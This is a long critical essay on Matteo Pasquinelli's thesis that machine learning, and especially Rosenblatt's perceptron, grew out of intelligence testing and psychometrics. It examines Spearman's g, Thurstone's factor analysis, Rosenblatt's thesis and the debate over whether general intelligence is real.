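# Matteo Pasquinelli on intelligence testing and the origins of machine learning

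## What Pasquinelli claims, and how intelligence came to be measured

Matteo Pasquinelli is an associate professor in philosophy of science at Ca' Foscari University of Venice, where, according to the *Biography* on his website, he coordinates a five-year European research project on AI models. His book *The Eye of the Master* (2023), a social history of artificial intelligence, won the 2024 Deutscher Memorial Prize, a yearly award for writing in or about the Marxist tradition. Pasquinelli argues that AI systems copy the way people have already organised their work, whereas the usual history of AI begins with attempts to copy logical reasoning or the nerve cells of the brain. More specifically, he holds that the mathematics of artificial neural networks (programs that learn to sort data by adjusting a large set of numerical weights) came from psychologists who wanted to measure intelligence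 and rank people by it. The claim about psychologists is easier to check, but he reaches it through his argument about labour, which starts with a French government project of 1791.

### Babbage's two principles

In that year the revolutionary government asked the mathematician Gaspard de Prony for new tables of logarithms, to go with a plan for dividing the right angle into 100 degrees. De Prony took his method from Adam Smith's account of the division of labour in pin-making. A few mathematicians chose the formulas, a middle group broke these down into simple sums, and a large bottom group, which at times included unemployed hairdressers, did the adding and subtracting. Adding was enough because they used the method of differences. The squares 1, 4, 9, 16 and 25 differ by 3, 5, 7 and 9. These differences grow by 2 each time, so the next difference is 11 and the next square is 25 + 11 =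 36. (Pasquinelli mistakenly writes that the differences themselves stay constant.) The English mathematician Charles Babbage saw that wheels could do the bottom group's work and designed a calculating machine to do it, the Difference Engine, which he never finished.

Pasquinelli draws two principles from this history. The first, which he calls the labour theory of the machine, is that a machine imitates, and then replaces, a division of labour that people had already worked out among themselves, as when wheels took over calculation from clerks. The second is the principle of labour calculation, better known as the Babbage principle. In *On the economy of machinery and manufactures* (1832), Babbage wrote that dividing labour, mental as well as mechanical, lets an employer buy precisely the quantity of skill each process needs. The employer then need not pay a mathematician to do addition.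 But to buy skill in exact quantities, the employer must know how much each step takes, and splitting up the work makes this visible. Pasquinelli combines the two principles in the labour theory of automation, which holds that machines copy an existing division of labour and also measure it.

The theory fits the Difference Engine well, since de Prony's clerks came first and Babbage set out to replace them. Babbage's motive is less clear. He wrote in his preface that the manual on manufactures resulted from the engine, which had led him to spend ten years visiting workshops. Pasquinelli quotes this remark but distrusts it. He suggests that Babbage went into the factories because of an earlier problem, how to organise and discipline workers, but he poses this as a question and cites no document to support it.

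The book's last chapter, which the magazine e-flux also printed, moves from workshops to psychology. Pasquinelli (2023) writes in *The Automation of General Intelligence* that any division of labour "entails a metrics", meaning that it involves measuring how efficiently people work. This also means judging classes of skill, which amounts to a social ranking. Inside a single factory, work could be measured with a clock. As the division of labour spread across whole societies, managing it required new instruments. One of these, at the end of the nineteenth century, was psychometrics, the branch of psychology that measures abilities and traits by statistical analysis of test answers. Pasquinelli considers this change from measuring labour to measuring workers' minds a key transition for both management and technology.

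The passage is also brief. Pasquinelli names no factory measure that psychologists adopted and no employer who asked them for one. The people who developed the statistics worked mostly with schoolchildren. Their methods need some explaining because the rest of the argument depends on them.

### Correlation, and Binet's test

The basic tool is correlation, which the English statistician Francis Galton introduced in 1888 and his follower Karl Pearson put into its standard form in the 1890s. Galton had also coined the word eugenics, in 1883, for the programme of improving a population by controlling who has children. To find the correlation between a class's scores on two tests, a statistician expresses each score as a distance above or below the class average for that test, measured in standard deviations, the usual unit for how widely scores scatter. The statistician then multiplies each pupil's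 two distances together and averages the products over the class. The result ranges from -1 to 1. It is 1 if the two sets of scores rise and fall together exactly, close to 0 if there is no tendency either way, and negative if pupils who do well on one test tend to do badly on the other.

Before psychologists used correlation coefficients, they relied on impressions, which were poor. Around 1893, J. Gilbert tested some 1,200 children in New Haven and reported that the bright ones reacted much more quickly than the dull. Another American psychologist, Seashore, tested how finely children could tell musical tones apart and declared that this had no relation at all to general mental ability. Charles Spearman later calculated correlations of 0.19 from Gilbert's published data and 0.24 from Seashore's, so the relation Seashore had denied was slightly stronger than the one Gilbert had thought conspicuous.

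The French psychologist Alfred Binet took a more practical approach. In 1905 he and Théodore Simon published thirty short tasks, arranged in order of difficulty, to identify children who needed special teaching. Later versions sorted the tasks by the age at which most children could do them, which gave each child a "mental age". Other psychologists divided this by the child's real age to get the intelligence quotient, or IQ. Binet's scale produces a score but does not show whether the tasks behind it have anything in common, which was Spearman's question.

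### Spearman's single factor

Spearman came to psychology late. He served in the army from 1883 to 1897 before studying at Leipzig, where the experimental psychologist Wilhelm Wundt influenced him (Testa and Brandes, 2024, *On Charles Spearman's 1904 work, "'General Intelligence,' Objectively Determined and Measured"*). In *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured* (1904), Spearman tested how well pupils at a village school and a preparatory school could distinguish tones, shades and weights, and compared the results with ratings from their teachers and examiners.

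The raw correlations were modest, averaging 0.38 in the village school. Imprecise measurement lowers correlations, so Spearman corrected for it. The different ratings of intelligence correlated with one another at only 0.55, and the different sensory tests at only 0.25. Dividing 0.38 by the square root of 0.55 × 0.25 gives about 1, and he concluded that whatever the sensory tests had in common was the same thing that the ratings of intelligence had in common. The correction is still a standard tool, but it also magnifies noise. In the preparatory school, one formula gave him 1.04, an impossible value for a correlation, and another gave 0.96. He took the mean and reported exactly 1.

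His more lasting idea was a model of where correlations come from. Suppose each test score is the sum of two parts. One part is general intelligence, or *g*, multiplied by a strength that says how far this test depends on it; the other part is an ability specific to the test. The specific parts have nothing to do with *g* or with one another, so they cancel out when one averages the products of two tests' scores, and only the strengths remain. The correlation of any two tests is then the product of their strengths. With four tests that depend on *g* with strengths 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5, the correlations come out like this:

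| | Test A (0.9) | Test B (0.8) | Test C (0.6) | Test D (0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test A | | 0.72 | 0.54 | 0.45 |
| Test B | 0.72 | | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Test C | 0.54 | 0.48 | | 0.30 |
| Test D | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.30 | |

The numbers fall from left to right along every row and from top to bottom down every column. Spearman called this order a hierarchy, and in 1904 he took it as a sign that one common factor lay behind the scores. He and his students later used a stricter criterion. If one splits the four tests into two pairs and multiplies the two pairs' correlations, the product is the same for every split: 0.72 × 0.30 = 0.54 × 0.40 = 0.45 × 0.48 = 0.216. The products must agree because each contains all four strengths once (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.5). In practice the psychologist starts with only the table of correlations, checks whether the products agree, and if they do, works back to the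 strengths.

In the preparatory school, Spearman found correlations of 0.83 between classics and French, 0.78 between classics and English, 0.70 between classics and mathematics, 0.67 between French and English, 0.67 between French and mathematics, and 0.64 between English and mathematics. Multiplying each correlation by the one between the other two subjects gives products of 0.53, 0.52 and 0.47. This is a decent fit to the equal products that a single common factor would produce, but the school supplied only thirty-three boys, and in a group that small chance can easily move a correlation by 0.1. Spearman's wording was more careful than his reputation suggests. He wrote that the different branches of intellectual activity share "some common fundamental Function (or group of Functions)", and he left open what it was. Equal products mean that a single factor would be enough to account for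 the correlations, but they don't establish that a single thing in the head causes them.

One passage in Spearman's founding paper of the field suits Pasquinelli's argument better than anything about factories. Spearman hoped his method would give public examinations a rational basis. Examiners would find out how well each subject measures general intelligence, and then how much general intelligence matters for a given post compared with, say, honesty or physical constitution. This would replace protests that marks in Greek syntax do not show who can command troops or administer provinces. Spearman was therefore already considering how to match people to jobs, though the jobs were those of officers and colonial officials and the measures came from the classroom.

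### Thurstone's several factors

The products are often unequal. In *The Vectors of Mind*, a magazine column on the history of this mathematics, Deakin (2012) works through data from the 1920s on 140 seventh-grade children who took two reading tests and two arithmetic tests. The reading tests correlated with each other at 0.70 and the arithmetic tests at 0.59, while the correlations between reading and arithmetic ran from -0.06 to 0.26. The three products are about 0.41, 0.02 and slightly below zero, a pattern that no single factor can produce.

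The analyst then looks for more factors. Deakin sets out a version of the procedure that the statistician Harold Hotelling published in 1933. The analyst first finds the strengths whose products come as near as possible to the whole table, then subtracts those products. If the remainder is still large, the analyst extracts a second factor from it in the same way, and repeats the process until little is left. For the 140 children, the first factor accounted for 46% of the variation in scores and looked like general ability. The second accounted for 37% and separated children who were better at reading from those who were better at arithmetic. Statisticians distinguish Hotelling's technique, principal component analysis, from factor analysis in the narrow sense, but both are used to explain many correlations by a few quantities that nobody has observed directly.

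The American psychologist Louis Leon Thurstone developed this general approach. In *The Vectors of Mind*, his presidential address to the American Psychological Association, Thurstone (1934) treated Spearman's method as the special case in which one factor is enough, and complained that researchers usually got it to work by throwing out the tests that did not fit. He published a book of the same title in 1935. Thurstone described each test geometrically, as an arrow, or vector, in a space with one dimension for every independent factor. The correlation between two tests free of measurement error is the cosine of the angle between their arrows. Tests that correlate perfectly point the same way, tests with a correlation of 0.5 are 60 degrees apart, and uncorrelated tests are at right angles. Tests of similar abilities therefore form clusters. In one set of nine tests, Thurstone found a cluster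 of five verbal tests and another of four practical tests, such as mazes and picture puzzles.

This picture was a problem for *g*. Another psychologist had used a set of twenty tests to support Spearman, but those tests also fell into a verbal and a perceptual cluster. That psychologist had taken one cluster as general intelligence and attributed the rest to verbal ability. Thurstone replied that it would be just as logical to call the verbal cluster general and treat perception as the special skill. In 1938 he proposed seven separate abilities, including number facility, word fluency and spatial visualisation, and no general factor. According to Deakin, nobody now defends those seven, and there is still no agreement on how many abilities there are.

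For the history of AI, though, the method's use beyond intelligence matters more than the number of abilities. Thurstone applied it to sixty adjectives that 1,300 people had used to describe someone they knew, and found that five factors could account for all 1,770 correlations. He also applied it to psychiatric patients' symptoms, and was collecting students' likes and dislikes among eighty occupations to analyze in the same way. His wife, Thelma Thurstone, used it on students' attitudes to subjects such as divorce and communism. By the mid-1930s psychologists had a general method for turning a table of numbers about almost anything into points and directions in a space of several dimensions.

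### The thesis

Pasquinelli sees this technique at work in the perceptron, the trainable neural network that the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt invented in 1957 to recognise images. In the introduction, he explains that the perceptron treats the pixels of an image as coordinates in a space of many dimensions. He writes that such methods came out of psychometrics and eugenics in the late nineteenth century, and that this one was "analogous to" Spearman's technique for general intelligence. In the next sentence he goes further, writing that the perceptron automated a statistical technique first used to measure people's intelligence and rank them in society by the result.

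Pasquinelli's introduction treats an analogy between intelligence testing and machine learning as if it showed that one descended from the other. Its dating is also loose. Galton's work on correlation dates from the late nineteenth century, but Spearman's paper appeared in 1904 and used only one common dimension. If the perceptron has an ancestor in psychology, Thurstone's many-dimensional spaces of the 1930s are a likelier candidate. By then, researchers were applying factor analysis to personality and politics as much as to intelligence.

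Pasquinelli makes this argument mainly in one section of chapter 9, "The new vectors of mind", which is about a fiftieth of the book. It otherwise appears only in a paragraph or two of the introduction and a few pages of the conclusion. In his 2026 essay *AI as a Measure of Human Intelligence*, he calls it "well known, but not emphasised enough" that deep learning, the many-layered form of neural network now in use, has its roots in psychometrics. The essay adds no new evidence about Rosenblatt, so the case still rests on chapter 9's account of Rosenblatt's years as a psychology student.

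## The evidence that the perceptron came from psychological statistics

Pasquinelli's account of Rosenblatt's student years relies on research by the historian Jonathan Penn. Penn's Cambridge dissertation, *Inventing Intelligence* (2020), examined the early careers of four founders of AI and linked each to older fields. It linked Rosenblatt to statistics and to the ideas of Friedrich Hayek, an economist who also theorised that the mind is a network of connections. Pasquinelli takes up the link to statistics. He reports that Rosenblatt spent his doctorate at Cornell University analysing a personality questionnaire, and concludes that the perceptron grew out of that work.

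Pasquinelli makes three claims within two paragraphs without separating them: that Rosenblatt knew psychometrics, that the perceptron's mathematics resembles that of psychometrics, and that Rosenblatt took this mathematics from psychometrics. These claims need different evidence. Many psychologists of the 1950s knew factor analysis and never built a neural network, and two methods can share mathematics simply because it has many uses.

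### Rosenblatt's thesis and the k-coefficient

*Perceptron* (Dobson and Mosteirin, 2025), a book of poems and biography about Rosenblatt, describes his thesis. He contacted a random sample of 300 Cornell undergraduates, and 201 of them filled in his 600-item questionnaire for three dollars each. Many of the items were about home life before the age of twelve. A typical item put two opposite statements at the ends of a five-point scale, for instance that the student's mother had always found something wrong, or that she had practically never criticised. Rosenblatt wanted to know how early family experience was related to anxiety and personality in adults, but he mainly needed data to try out a new statistic, the k-coefficient.

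Rosenblatt designed the k-coefficient to reduce arithmetic. Psychologists used multiple correlation to find out how well several variables together predict another, and the work grows roughly with the cube of the number of variables. Rosenblatt estimated that a calculation that needs 1,000 steps for five variables needs 64,000 for twenty. At that rate, 600 variables would need about 1.7 billion. Rosenblatt instead compared the records two at a time, put the results in a table, and used the table to calculate a curve whose lowest point gave the value of k. This value estimated the combined effect of one group of variables, such as childhood experiences, on another, such as signs of anxiety.

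Pasquinelli calls this "a method of factor analysis", which seems to be wrong. Rosenblatt started with two groups of variables that he had already separated and estimated how strongly one bore on the other, whereas factor analysis looks for hidden factors behind a table of correlations. The k-coefficient is therefore related to multiple regression, the standard technique for predicting one variable from several others. Dobson and Mosteirin, who quote the thesis at length, never call it factor analysis. Pasquinelli's note to the sentence cites two books by Thurstone but not the thesis. Rosenblatt probably did know factor analysis, since his thesis reviewed the development of earlier statistical methods.

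To make the comparisons, he built a machine, the Electronic Profile Analyzing Computer or EPAC, which he nicknamed the "idiot brain". It read two completed forms at a time and produced a number called D². In the psychology of the early 1950s, D² usually meant the sum of the squared differences between two people's scores. If one student answers three items with 1, 4 and 5 and another with 2, 4 and 3, the differences are 1, 0 and 2, and D² is 1 + 0 + 4 = 5. (Dobson and Mosteirin write at one point that the EPAC calculated k itself, but in their fuller description it stops at D² and Rosenblatt did the rest on general-purpose computers.)

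*American Scientist* reported in 1954 that the EPAC solved in two seconds a problem that took 15 minutes with a desk calculator. If that problem was comparing one pair of students, the machine cut the time needed to compare all 20,100 pairs among the 201 students from about 5,000 hours to about 11.

The claim that Rosenblatt knew psychometrics holds up well. He designed a long personality questionnaire, invented a statistic for it and built the hardware to process it. His thesis was about personality, though, not intelligence. Pasquinelli also concludes that in this case "metrics anticipates automation", because Rosenblatt took the tools that measured a cognitive task and used them to automate the same task. But Rosenblatt did not automate anything he had measured, since the questionnaire measured what students remembered about their parents and the perceptron recognised shapes.

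### How the perceptron works

Rosenblatt first ran the perceptron in 1957 as a program on an IBM 704, a general-purpose computer. The hardware version, the Mark I Perceptron, followed in 1960. Triple Ampersand's *Kernelled Connections* (2020), an essay on the machine's history, draws on the operators' manual to explain its parts. A slide projector cast a letter or simple shape onto a 20-by-20 grid of light sensors. Wires ran from the sensors to 512 association units, each of which received signals from at most 40 sensors, chosen almost at random. An association unit added up its signals and switched on if the total passed a threshold. The wiring between the sensors and the association units stayed the same throughout training.

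The machine learned in the next set of connections, which ran from the association units to eight response units. Each connection had a weight, set by an adjustable resistor that a small motor could turn. A response unit added up the signals from the active association units, each multiplied by its weight, and switched on if the sum was high enough. One response unit could therefore make one yes-or-no classification, such as whether the picture showed a square. With 512 association units, the machine had 512 × 8 = 4,096 adjustable weights.

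The best-known rule for setting the weights corrects errors. If the unit fails to fire when it should, the rule raises the weight of every input that was on. If the unit fires when it should not, the rule lowers those weights. Take images with only two pixels and leave out the association units. The unit should fire for the image (1,0), in which only the first pixel is lit, and stay off for (0,1). It fires if the weighted sum is greater than 0. Suppose the weights happen to start at (0,1) and each correction is 1:

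| Weights | Image | Weighted sum | Should it fire? | Does it fire? | New weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0,1) | (1,0) | 0 | Yes | No | (1,1) |
| (1,1) | (0,1) | 1 | No | Yes | (1,0) |
| (1,0) | (1,0) | 1 | Yes | Yes | (1,0) |
| (1,0) | (0,1) | 0 | No | No | (1,0) |

After two corrections, the unit classifies both images correctly and the weights stop changing. This takes longer with more pixels and more images, but the rule always finds weights that classify every image correctly in a finite number of steps, if such weights exist.

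Rosenblatt began with a different rule. *The Perceptron* (Rosenblatt, 1958) presented psychologists with a theory in which association units gained strength whenever they were active, whether or not the machine had made a mistake. The experimenter taught the machine by holding its response at the right answer while showing it examples. In an article for his laboratory's magazine, Rosenblatt (1958) predicted that a perceptron trained this way on 100 squares and 100 circles, with 100 association units for each of two responses, would be right 92% of the time on a figure it had already seen and 85% of the time on a new one.

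By 1960 the Mark I manual also included error correction. Pasquinelli's own notes trace the training procedure to a source outside psychometrics, a 1954 paper by Belmont Farley and Wesley Clark, who had simulated self-organising networks on a digital computer.

### Answers and images as points

The resemblance Pasquinelli has in mind is geometrical. Each two-pixel image can be drawn as a point on paper, with the first pixel giving its distance to the right and the second its distance upwards. The weights define a straight line where the weighted sum is exactly 0, and the unit fires for every point on one side of it. Learning turns this line until it separates the two kinds of image. In the example, the line starts along the horizontal axis and ends along the vertical axis, with (1,0) on the firing side and (0,1) on the line itself, where the unit stays off.

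An image of 400 pixels is likewise a point, but in a space of 400 dimensions, where the boundary is a flat surface called a hyperplane. A set of 600 answers is a point in a space of 600 dimensions. Images that are nearly the same pixel by pixel lie close together, as do students who gave nearly the same answers. If D² had its usual meaning, the EPAC's output was the square of the distance between two such points. This calculation is a better example for Pasquinelli's purposes than factor analysis, and it supports his view that Rosenblatt had handled data of this form before he worked on images.

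Pasquinelli then makes a mistake about the machine. He gives each of the eight simple perceptrons in the Mark I 400 trainable weights, one for each pixel, and describes its hyperplane as an equation with 400 unknowns. His own total of 4,096 weights implies 512 for each. (He also confuses the Mark I Perceptron with the Harvard Mark I, a different computer that John von Neumann used for the Manhattan Project.)

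The difference between 400 and 512 matters because the Mark I first turned each image into a list of 512 on-or-off values, one for each association unit, and drew its boundary among those lists rather than among the images as the sensors received them. An association unit might, for example, come on only when two particular pixels were both lit, and no weighted sum of single pixels carries that information. A boundary that is flat in the space of association units can therefore be bent in the space of pixels, and can separate images that no flat boundary among the pixels could.

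The lists of 512 are still points in a vector space, so the general comparison with psychometrics still holds. It is harder to accept that Rosenblatt looked at a grid of pixels, saw a table of test answers and applied the same method. Each dimension in the Mark I is an almost random mixture of up to 40 pixels, whereas each dimension in a questionnaire is a question somebody wrote for a purpose. Rosenblatt wanted this randomness because he meant to show that a disorderly network could organise itself.

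The two machines also used their points differently. Pasquinelli writes that the perceptron computed similarity between images in the same way that psychometrics computed it between psychological profiles. The EPAC did compare one record with another, but the perceptron keeps no images to compare with. Examples change its weights, and a new image passes through the connections. Rosenblatt considered this essential. His 1958 paper opens by distinguishing two theories of memory. According to one, the brain stores coded copies of what it has seen and recognises a thing by matching it against them. According to the other, which Rosenblatt accepted, the brain stores only new connections, so recognition needs no separate act of comparison. If he had the EPAC in mind when he wrote this, it would have been as an example of the approach he rejected.

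### Factor analysis and Fisher's discriminant

Factor analysis and the perceptron solve different problems, even with the same points in the same space. The data for factor analysis have no labels marking which children are good readers, and the psychologist names the factors only afterwards. The perceptron, at least in the form of training that made it famous, needs examples labelled with the right answer.

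Suppose someone has a thousand pictures of the letters E and F, some with the letter on the left of the grid and some with it on the right. Factor analysis of the pixels gives one result for the whole collection, and its main factor may well reflect the letter's position rather than which letter it is. A perceptron trained on the same pictures can learn to tell E from F, or left from right, depending on which labels the trainer supplies. It does not use differences that don't help with that distinction, however much of the variation they account for.

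Pasquinelli could reply that Rosenblatt also hoped for a machine that would sort things without labels. The manual for the Mark I describes "spontaneous learning", in which the perceptron divides patterns into classes of its own making, much closer to how a psychologist looks for clusters among test scores. Rosenblatt admitted, however, that an early version ended up giving the same response to everything if nobody intervened. The method that today's neural networks inherited from the perceptron is mainly the adjustment of weights to reduce error, a procedure with no counterpart in Spearman's or Thurstone's work.

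A much closer relative is the linear discriminant, which the English statistician and eugenicist Ronald Fisher published in 1936. Fisher had the length and width of the petals and sepals for 50 flowers from each of three species of iris. Because he knew each flower's species, he could look for the weighted sum of the four measurements, or score, that best separated two species. His method makes the gap between the two species' average scores as large as possible relative to the scatter within each species. It then assigns a new flower to one of the two species according to whether its score falls above or below a cut-off.

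Dobson and Mosteirin happen to use Fisher's flowers to show how a perceptron works. Their trained program multiplies sepal length by -0.011, sepal width by -0.036, petal length by 0.052 and petal width by 0.022, adds the results and subtracts 0.01. It classifies a flower as *versicolor* if the total is above 0, and otherwise as *setosa*. A flower measuring 6.8, 3.1, 4.5 and 1.2 centimetres scores 0.064, so it is classified as *versicolor*, while one measuring 4.7, 3.0, 1.6 and 0.2 scores -0.082 and is classified as *setosa*. Fisher's method would give different weights, because it calculates them all at once from the averages and scatter of the measurements, while the perceptron adjusts them after each mistake and stops at the first set that classifies every training example correctly. But both methods learn a flat boundary from labelled examples.

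Fisher's paper appeared in the *Annals of Eugenics*, so it connects the perceptron's mathematics to the eugenics movement more closely than Spearman's work does. But this connection fits Pasquinelli's argument poorly, because Fisher was classifying plants, his technique did not come from intelligence testing, and Pasquinelli offers no evidence that Rosenblatt used it. Pasquinelli mentions Fisher only for other statistical methods.

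### Did one lead to the other?

Pasquinelli also claims that psychometrics led Rosenblatt to the perceptron. He writes that "probably towards the end of his PhD" Rosenblatt noticed that tables of test results looked just like digital images, and began to think of analysing both in the same way. Pasquinelli cites no letter, notebook or publication in which Rosenblatt makes the comparison. In the later essay, he drops the "probably" and states that the perceptron automated techniques that Rosenblatt "acquired from psychometrics".

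The dates do fit. Rosenblatt defended his thesis in February 1956. He said the perceptron project had already been running for more than a year when the US Navy began funding it in July 1957, so it must have started by the middle of 1956. His thesis would still have been fresh in his mind. But he described the project as an application of probability theory to memory and perception, and gave recent progress in brain physiology as one reason to expect success.

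In his paper for psychologists, Rosenblatt based the theory on four writers: Hayek; the psychologist Donald Hebb, who held that learning strengthens the connections between brain cells that are active together; and Albert Uttley and Ross Ashby, who worked on machines that adapt. He found Hebb and Hayek the most suggestive. He explained that he used statistics because he needed a mathematics for systems known only in outline. Earlier theorists had described nerve networks in symbolic logic, which works when one knows the complete wiring diagram. Nobody has such a diagram for the brain, and Rosenblatt assumed that most of its wiring is random at birth.

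The statistics in Rosenblatt's paper describe how a randomly wired machine behaves. The two most important quantities are the expected proportion of association units that a picture will switch on, and the probability that a unit which responds to one picture will also respond to another. Spearman and Thurstone used statistics for a different purpose, to find a pattern in a table of scores. Pasquinelli is right that Rosenblatt preferred statistics to logic, but Rosenblatt's stated reason had nothing to do with mental tests.

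Rosenblatt's long book, *Principles of Neurodynamics*, gives no more support to Pasquinelli's claim. In the preface, Rosenblatt (1962) denied that the programme was mainly about inventing devices for artificial intelligence, and he called the perceptron primarily a brain model. Pasquinelli himself lists the debts Rosenblatt acknowledged in the book to theorists of nerve networks such as Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts, to von Neumann, Uttley, Ashby, Hebb and Hayek, and to the Gestalt psychologists, who studied how people perceive wholes. He names no psychometrician among them, and he quotes no passage in which Rosenblatt draws on test statistics, either from the book or from the 1958 paper. Others at the time saw the project much as Rosenblatt did. The British statistician Good (1959), who might have been expected to recognise a borrowed statistical technique, counted Rosenblatt among those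 who hoped to learn from the physiology of the brain.

The absence of psychological statistics from Rosenblatt's acknowledgements does not prove that it had no influence on the perceptron. Scientists seldom cite what they learned in a methods course, and Rosenblatt may have had reasons to emphasise the brain. Dobson and Mosteirin suspect that he insisted on the brain model in 1962 partly to defend himself, after newspapers had promised a thinking robot and colleagues had attacked the project. But his 1958 paper already relies on the same brain theorists. He could also have drawn on parts of his training other than statistics. Two of his three supervisors, Robert MacLeod and Julian Hochberg, specialised in perception, and none specialised in statistics.

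Dobson and Mosteirin propose another connection between the thesis and the perceptron. The questionnaire asked whether fathers scolded and mothers criticised, and Rosenblatt later compared the training of his machine to reward and punishment. They conclude that he saw the person training a perceptron as something like a parent. This would make behaviourism, the psychology of learning by reward and punishment, the link between the two projects. Like Pasquinelli's argument, theirs rests on a likeness, which is weak evidence of descent, although here Rosenblatt at least used the words "reward" and "punishment" himself.

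The EPAC is the best documented link between psychometrics and the perceptron. Dobson and Mosteirin think building it was crucial preparation for the perceptron, because it taught Rosenblatt to design a special-purpose machine that took in examples from the outside world, at a time when hardly any psychology student built computers. Without a questionnaire to analyse, he would have had no reason to build it. Psychometrics did therefore contribute to the perceptron by giving Rosenblatt practice in engineering, but Pasquinelli has to show that it contributed to the mathematics.

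## General intelligence as a statistic, and what follows for AI

Pasquinelli also uses the history of psychometrics to argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that could do any mental task a person can, is an illusion. This argument depends more on what Spearman's *g* is than on what Rosenblatt was thinking in 1956. Pasquinelli writes that *g* contributed to the "reification" of intelligence. Reification means treating a statistical summary as a real thing with causes and effects.

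### Gould's criticism of *g*

The best-known version of this charge is in *The Mismeasure of Man* (1981) by the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould, which Pasquinelli cites. Gould thought Spearman, in his work on intelligence, had mistaken a factor he had calculated for something located in the brain. Shalizi (2007), in *g, a Statistical Myth*, shows the same kind of mistake with an example from a statistics course, which reduces ten measurements of different models of car to two factors that together account for 83% of the variation. The leading factor rises with price, engine size, length, weight and everything else except petrol mileage. One could call this factor size, but nobody thinks it is a hidden quantity that makes a car both long and heavy.

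Gould pointed out that *g* fits two opposite explanations equally well. Children who do well on most tests may have been born clever, or they may have had good schools, enough to eat and books at home. He also objected that the analyst can choose where to put the factors. Suppose that two reading tests and two arithmetic tests depend on two independent factors. To get the correlation between two tests, one multiplies their strengths on each factor and adds the two products. The table describes the same four tests in two ways:

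| | General ability | Reading rather than arithmetic | *or:* Reading ability | Arithmetic ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each reading test | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.14 |
| Each arithmetic test | 0.70 | -0.50 | 0.14 | 0.85 |

Both descriptions give a correlation of 0.74 between the two reading tests and 0.24 between a reading test and an arithmetic test. In Thurstone's geometry, turning the axes by 45 degrees is enough to remove the general factor. Gould asked how *g* could be a real entity if it depended on one of many possible ways of placing the axes.

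The psychologist John B. Carroll, a leading factor analyst, thought Gould had misunderstood the method. Carroll (1995), in *The Mismeasure of Man (commentary by J.B. Carroll)*, denied that factor analysts regard factors as physical things. He compared factors to abstractions like gravity and mass, which help explain what people observe. He considered it a hypothesis that a factor causes anything, one that further research has to confirm or reject. He agreed that factor analysis cannot separate heredity from environment, but said this was a job for other fields.

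Carroll also answered the objection about axes. Thurstone's rule for placing them was that each test should depend strongly on a few factors and hardly at all on the rest. The reading and arithmetic tests satisfy this rule best if the axes need not be at right angles, so that one runs straight through the reading tests and the other through the arithmetic tests. Reading ability and arithmetic ability then correlate at about 0.32, and the analyst can explain this by putting a general factor back in, one level up. Thurstone had accepted such a higher-level *g* by 1941. Pasquinelli leaves this out and presents only the seven separate abilities as Thurstone's answer to Spearman. Gould mentioned the higher-level *g* but called it weak, whereas Carroll estimated that it typically makes up about half of what a mental test shares with other tests.

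Carroll seems to be right about the axes, because rotating them cannot change the fact that people who read well also tend to be better at arithmetic, which is what *g* summarises. But he conceded that a *g* calculated from mostly verbal tests leans towards verbal ability, and that psychometricians still disagreed over whether *g* is one trait or a mixture of several. These points support Gould's doubt about causes better than the argument about axes does.

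### Thomson's alternative

The British educational psychologist Godfrey Thomson realised by 1914 that Spearman's correlations could appear without any general ability. Suppose the mind has 100 small abilities, all independent and equally important, and each test draws on a random selection of them. If one test uses 64 abilities and another uses 36, they share on average 64% of the 36, or 23.04. Their correlation is the number they share divided by the square root of 64 × 36, which gives 23.04 / 48 = 0.48.

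Spearman's model gives the same correlation for two tests that depend on *g* with strengths of 0.8 and 0.6, the square roots of 0.64 and 0.36. In general, a test that uses a given share of the abilities behaves, on average, like a test whose dependence on *g* is the square root of that share. Four tests that use 81, 64, 36 and 25 of the abilities therefore produce Spearman's full descending table, with its equal products, although no ability is common to all mental work.

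Shalizi simulated a version of this model. He gave 1,000 imaginary people 2,766 independent abilities and scored them on 11 tests, the number in an older edition of the widely used Wechsler intelligence scale. Every test used at least 232 abilities, but only three abilities played a part in all 11. A single factor still accounted for 48% of the variation in scores, and by a standard check, no second factor was needed. When he repeated the simulation 1,000 times, reassigning abilities to tests each time, a single factor accounted for 29% of the variation on average. The figure for real intelligence tests is usually around a third. The psychologist Eric Turkheimer argued in Cato Unbound (2007) that positive correlations among all ability tests do not show that the tests measure one dimension, because a table of positive correlations can require any number of dimensions.

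None of this disproves the existence of a single general ability. Shalizi compares factor analysis to a watch stopped at twelve, which is no evidence that it is noon, though it may be. The simple form of Thomson's model also has a problem, since real sets of tests such as the Wechsler fail the one-factor check that the imaginary tests passed. Bartholomew, Deary and Lawn (2009) updated the model in *A New Lease of Life for Thomson's Bonds Model of Intelligence*. In *Measuring mental capacity*, Bartholomew, Allerhand and Deary (2013) concluded that it and Spearman's model are statistically indistinguishable, even though they describe how the brain works quite differently.

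Tredoux (2025), in *A Gaggle of g's*, points out that Thomson explicitly declined to claim that the mind physically works this way, and he thinks the model only restates Spearman's ideas from another starting point. The arithmetic partly supports him. The total of all a person's abilities in Thomson's model correlates at 0.8 with the test that uses 64 of them, just as *g* does in Spearman's model. So *g* could be a total rather than a cause. It would still be a fact about a person, just as someone's wealth is real and worth knowing even if it consists of a house, some shares and a pension that are unrelated.

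Akbay's *Psychometric Intelligence Research* makes a more recent criticism, that research on *g* has been circular. Akbay contrasts it with the history of the thermometer, in which better instruments and a better understanding of temperature each led to the other. Psychologists checked intelligence tests against teachers' opinions and relied on correlations between test scores, without a theory of intelligence that was independent of the tests. Akbay notes that the content of the most popular tests has hardly changed in a century. This supports Pasquinelli's distrust of *g* as a scientific object, but psychologists' lack of progress does not show that *g* isn't real.

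### From tool to theory to machine

Pasquinelli connects reification with a thesis of the German psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer, who argued in *From Tools to Theories* (1991) that scientists often get their theories from the tools they use to evaluate evidence. By the early 1950s, half of the psychology departments in leading American universities taught Fisher's statistical methods and required graduate students to learn inferential statistics, the methods for drawing conclusions from a sample. By 1955, more than 80% of experimental articles in leading journals used such methods. Psychologists then began to describe the mind itself as a statistician.

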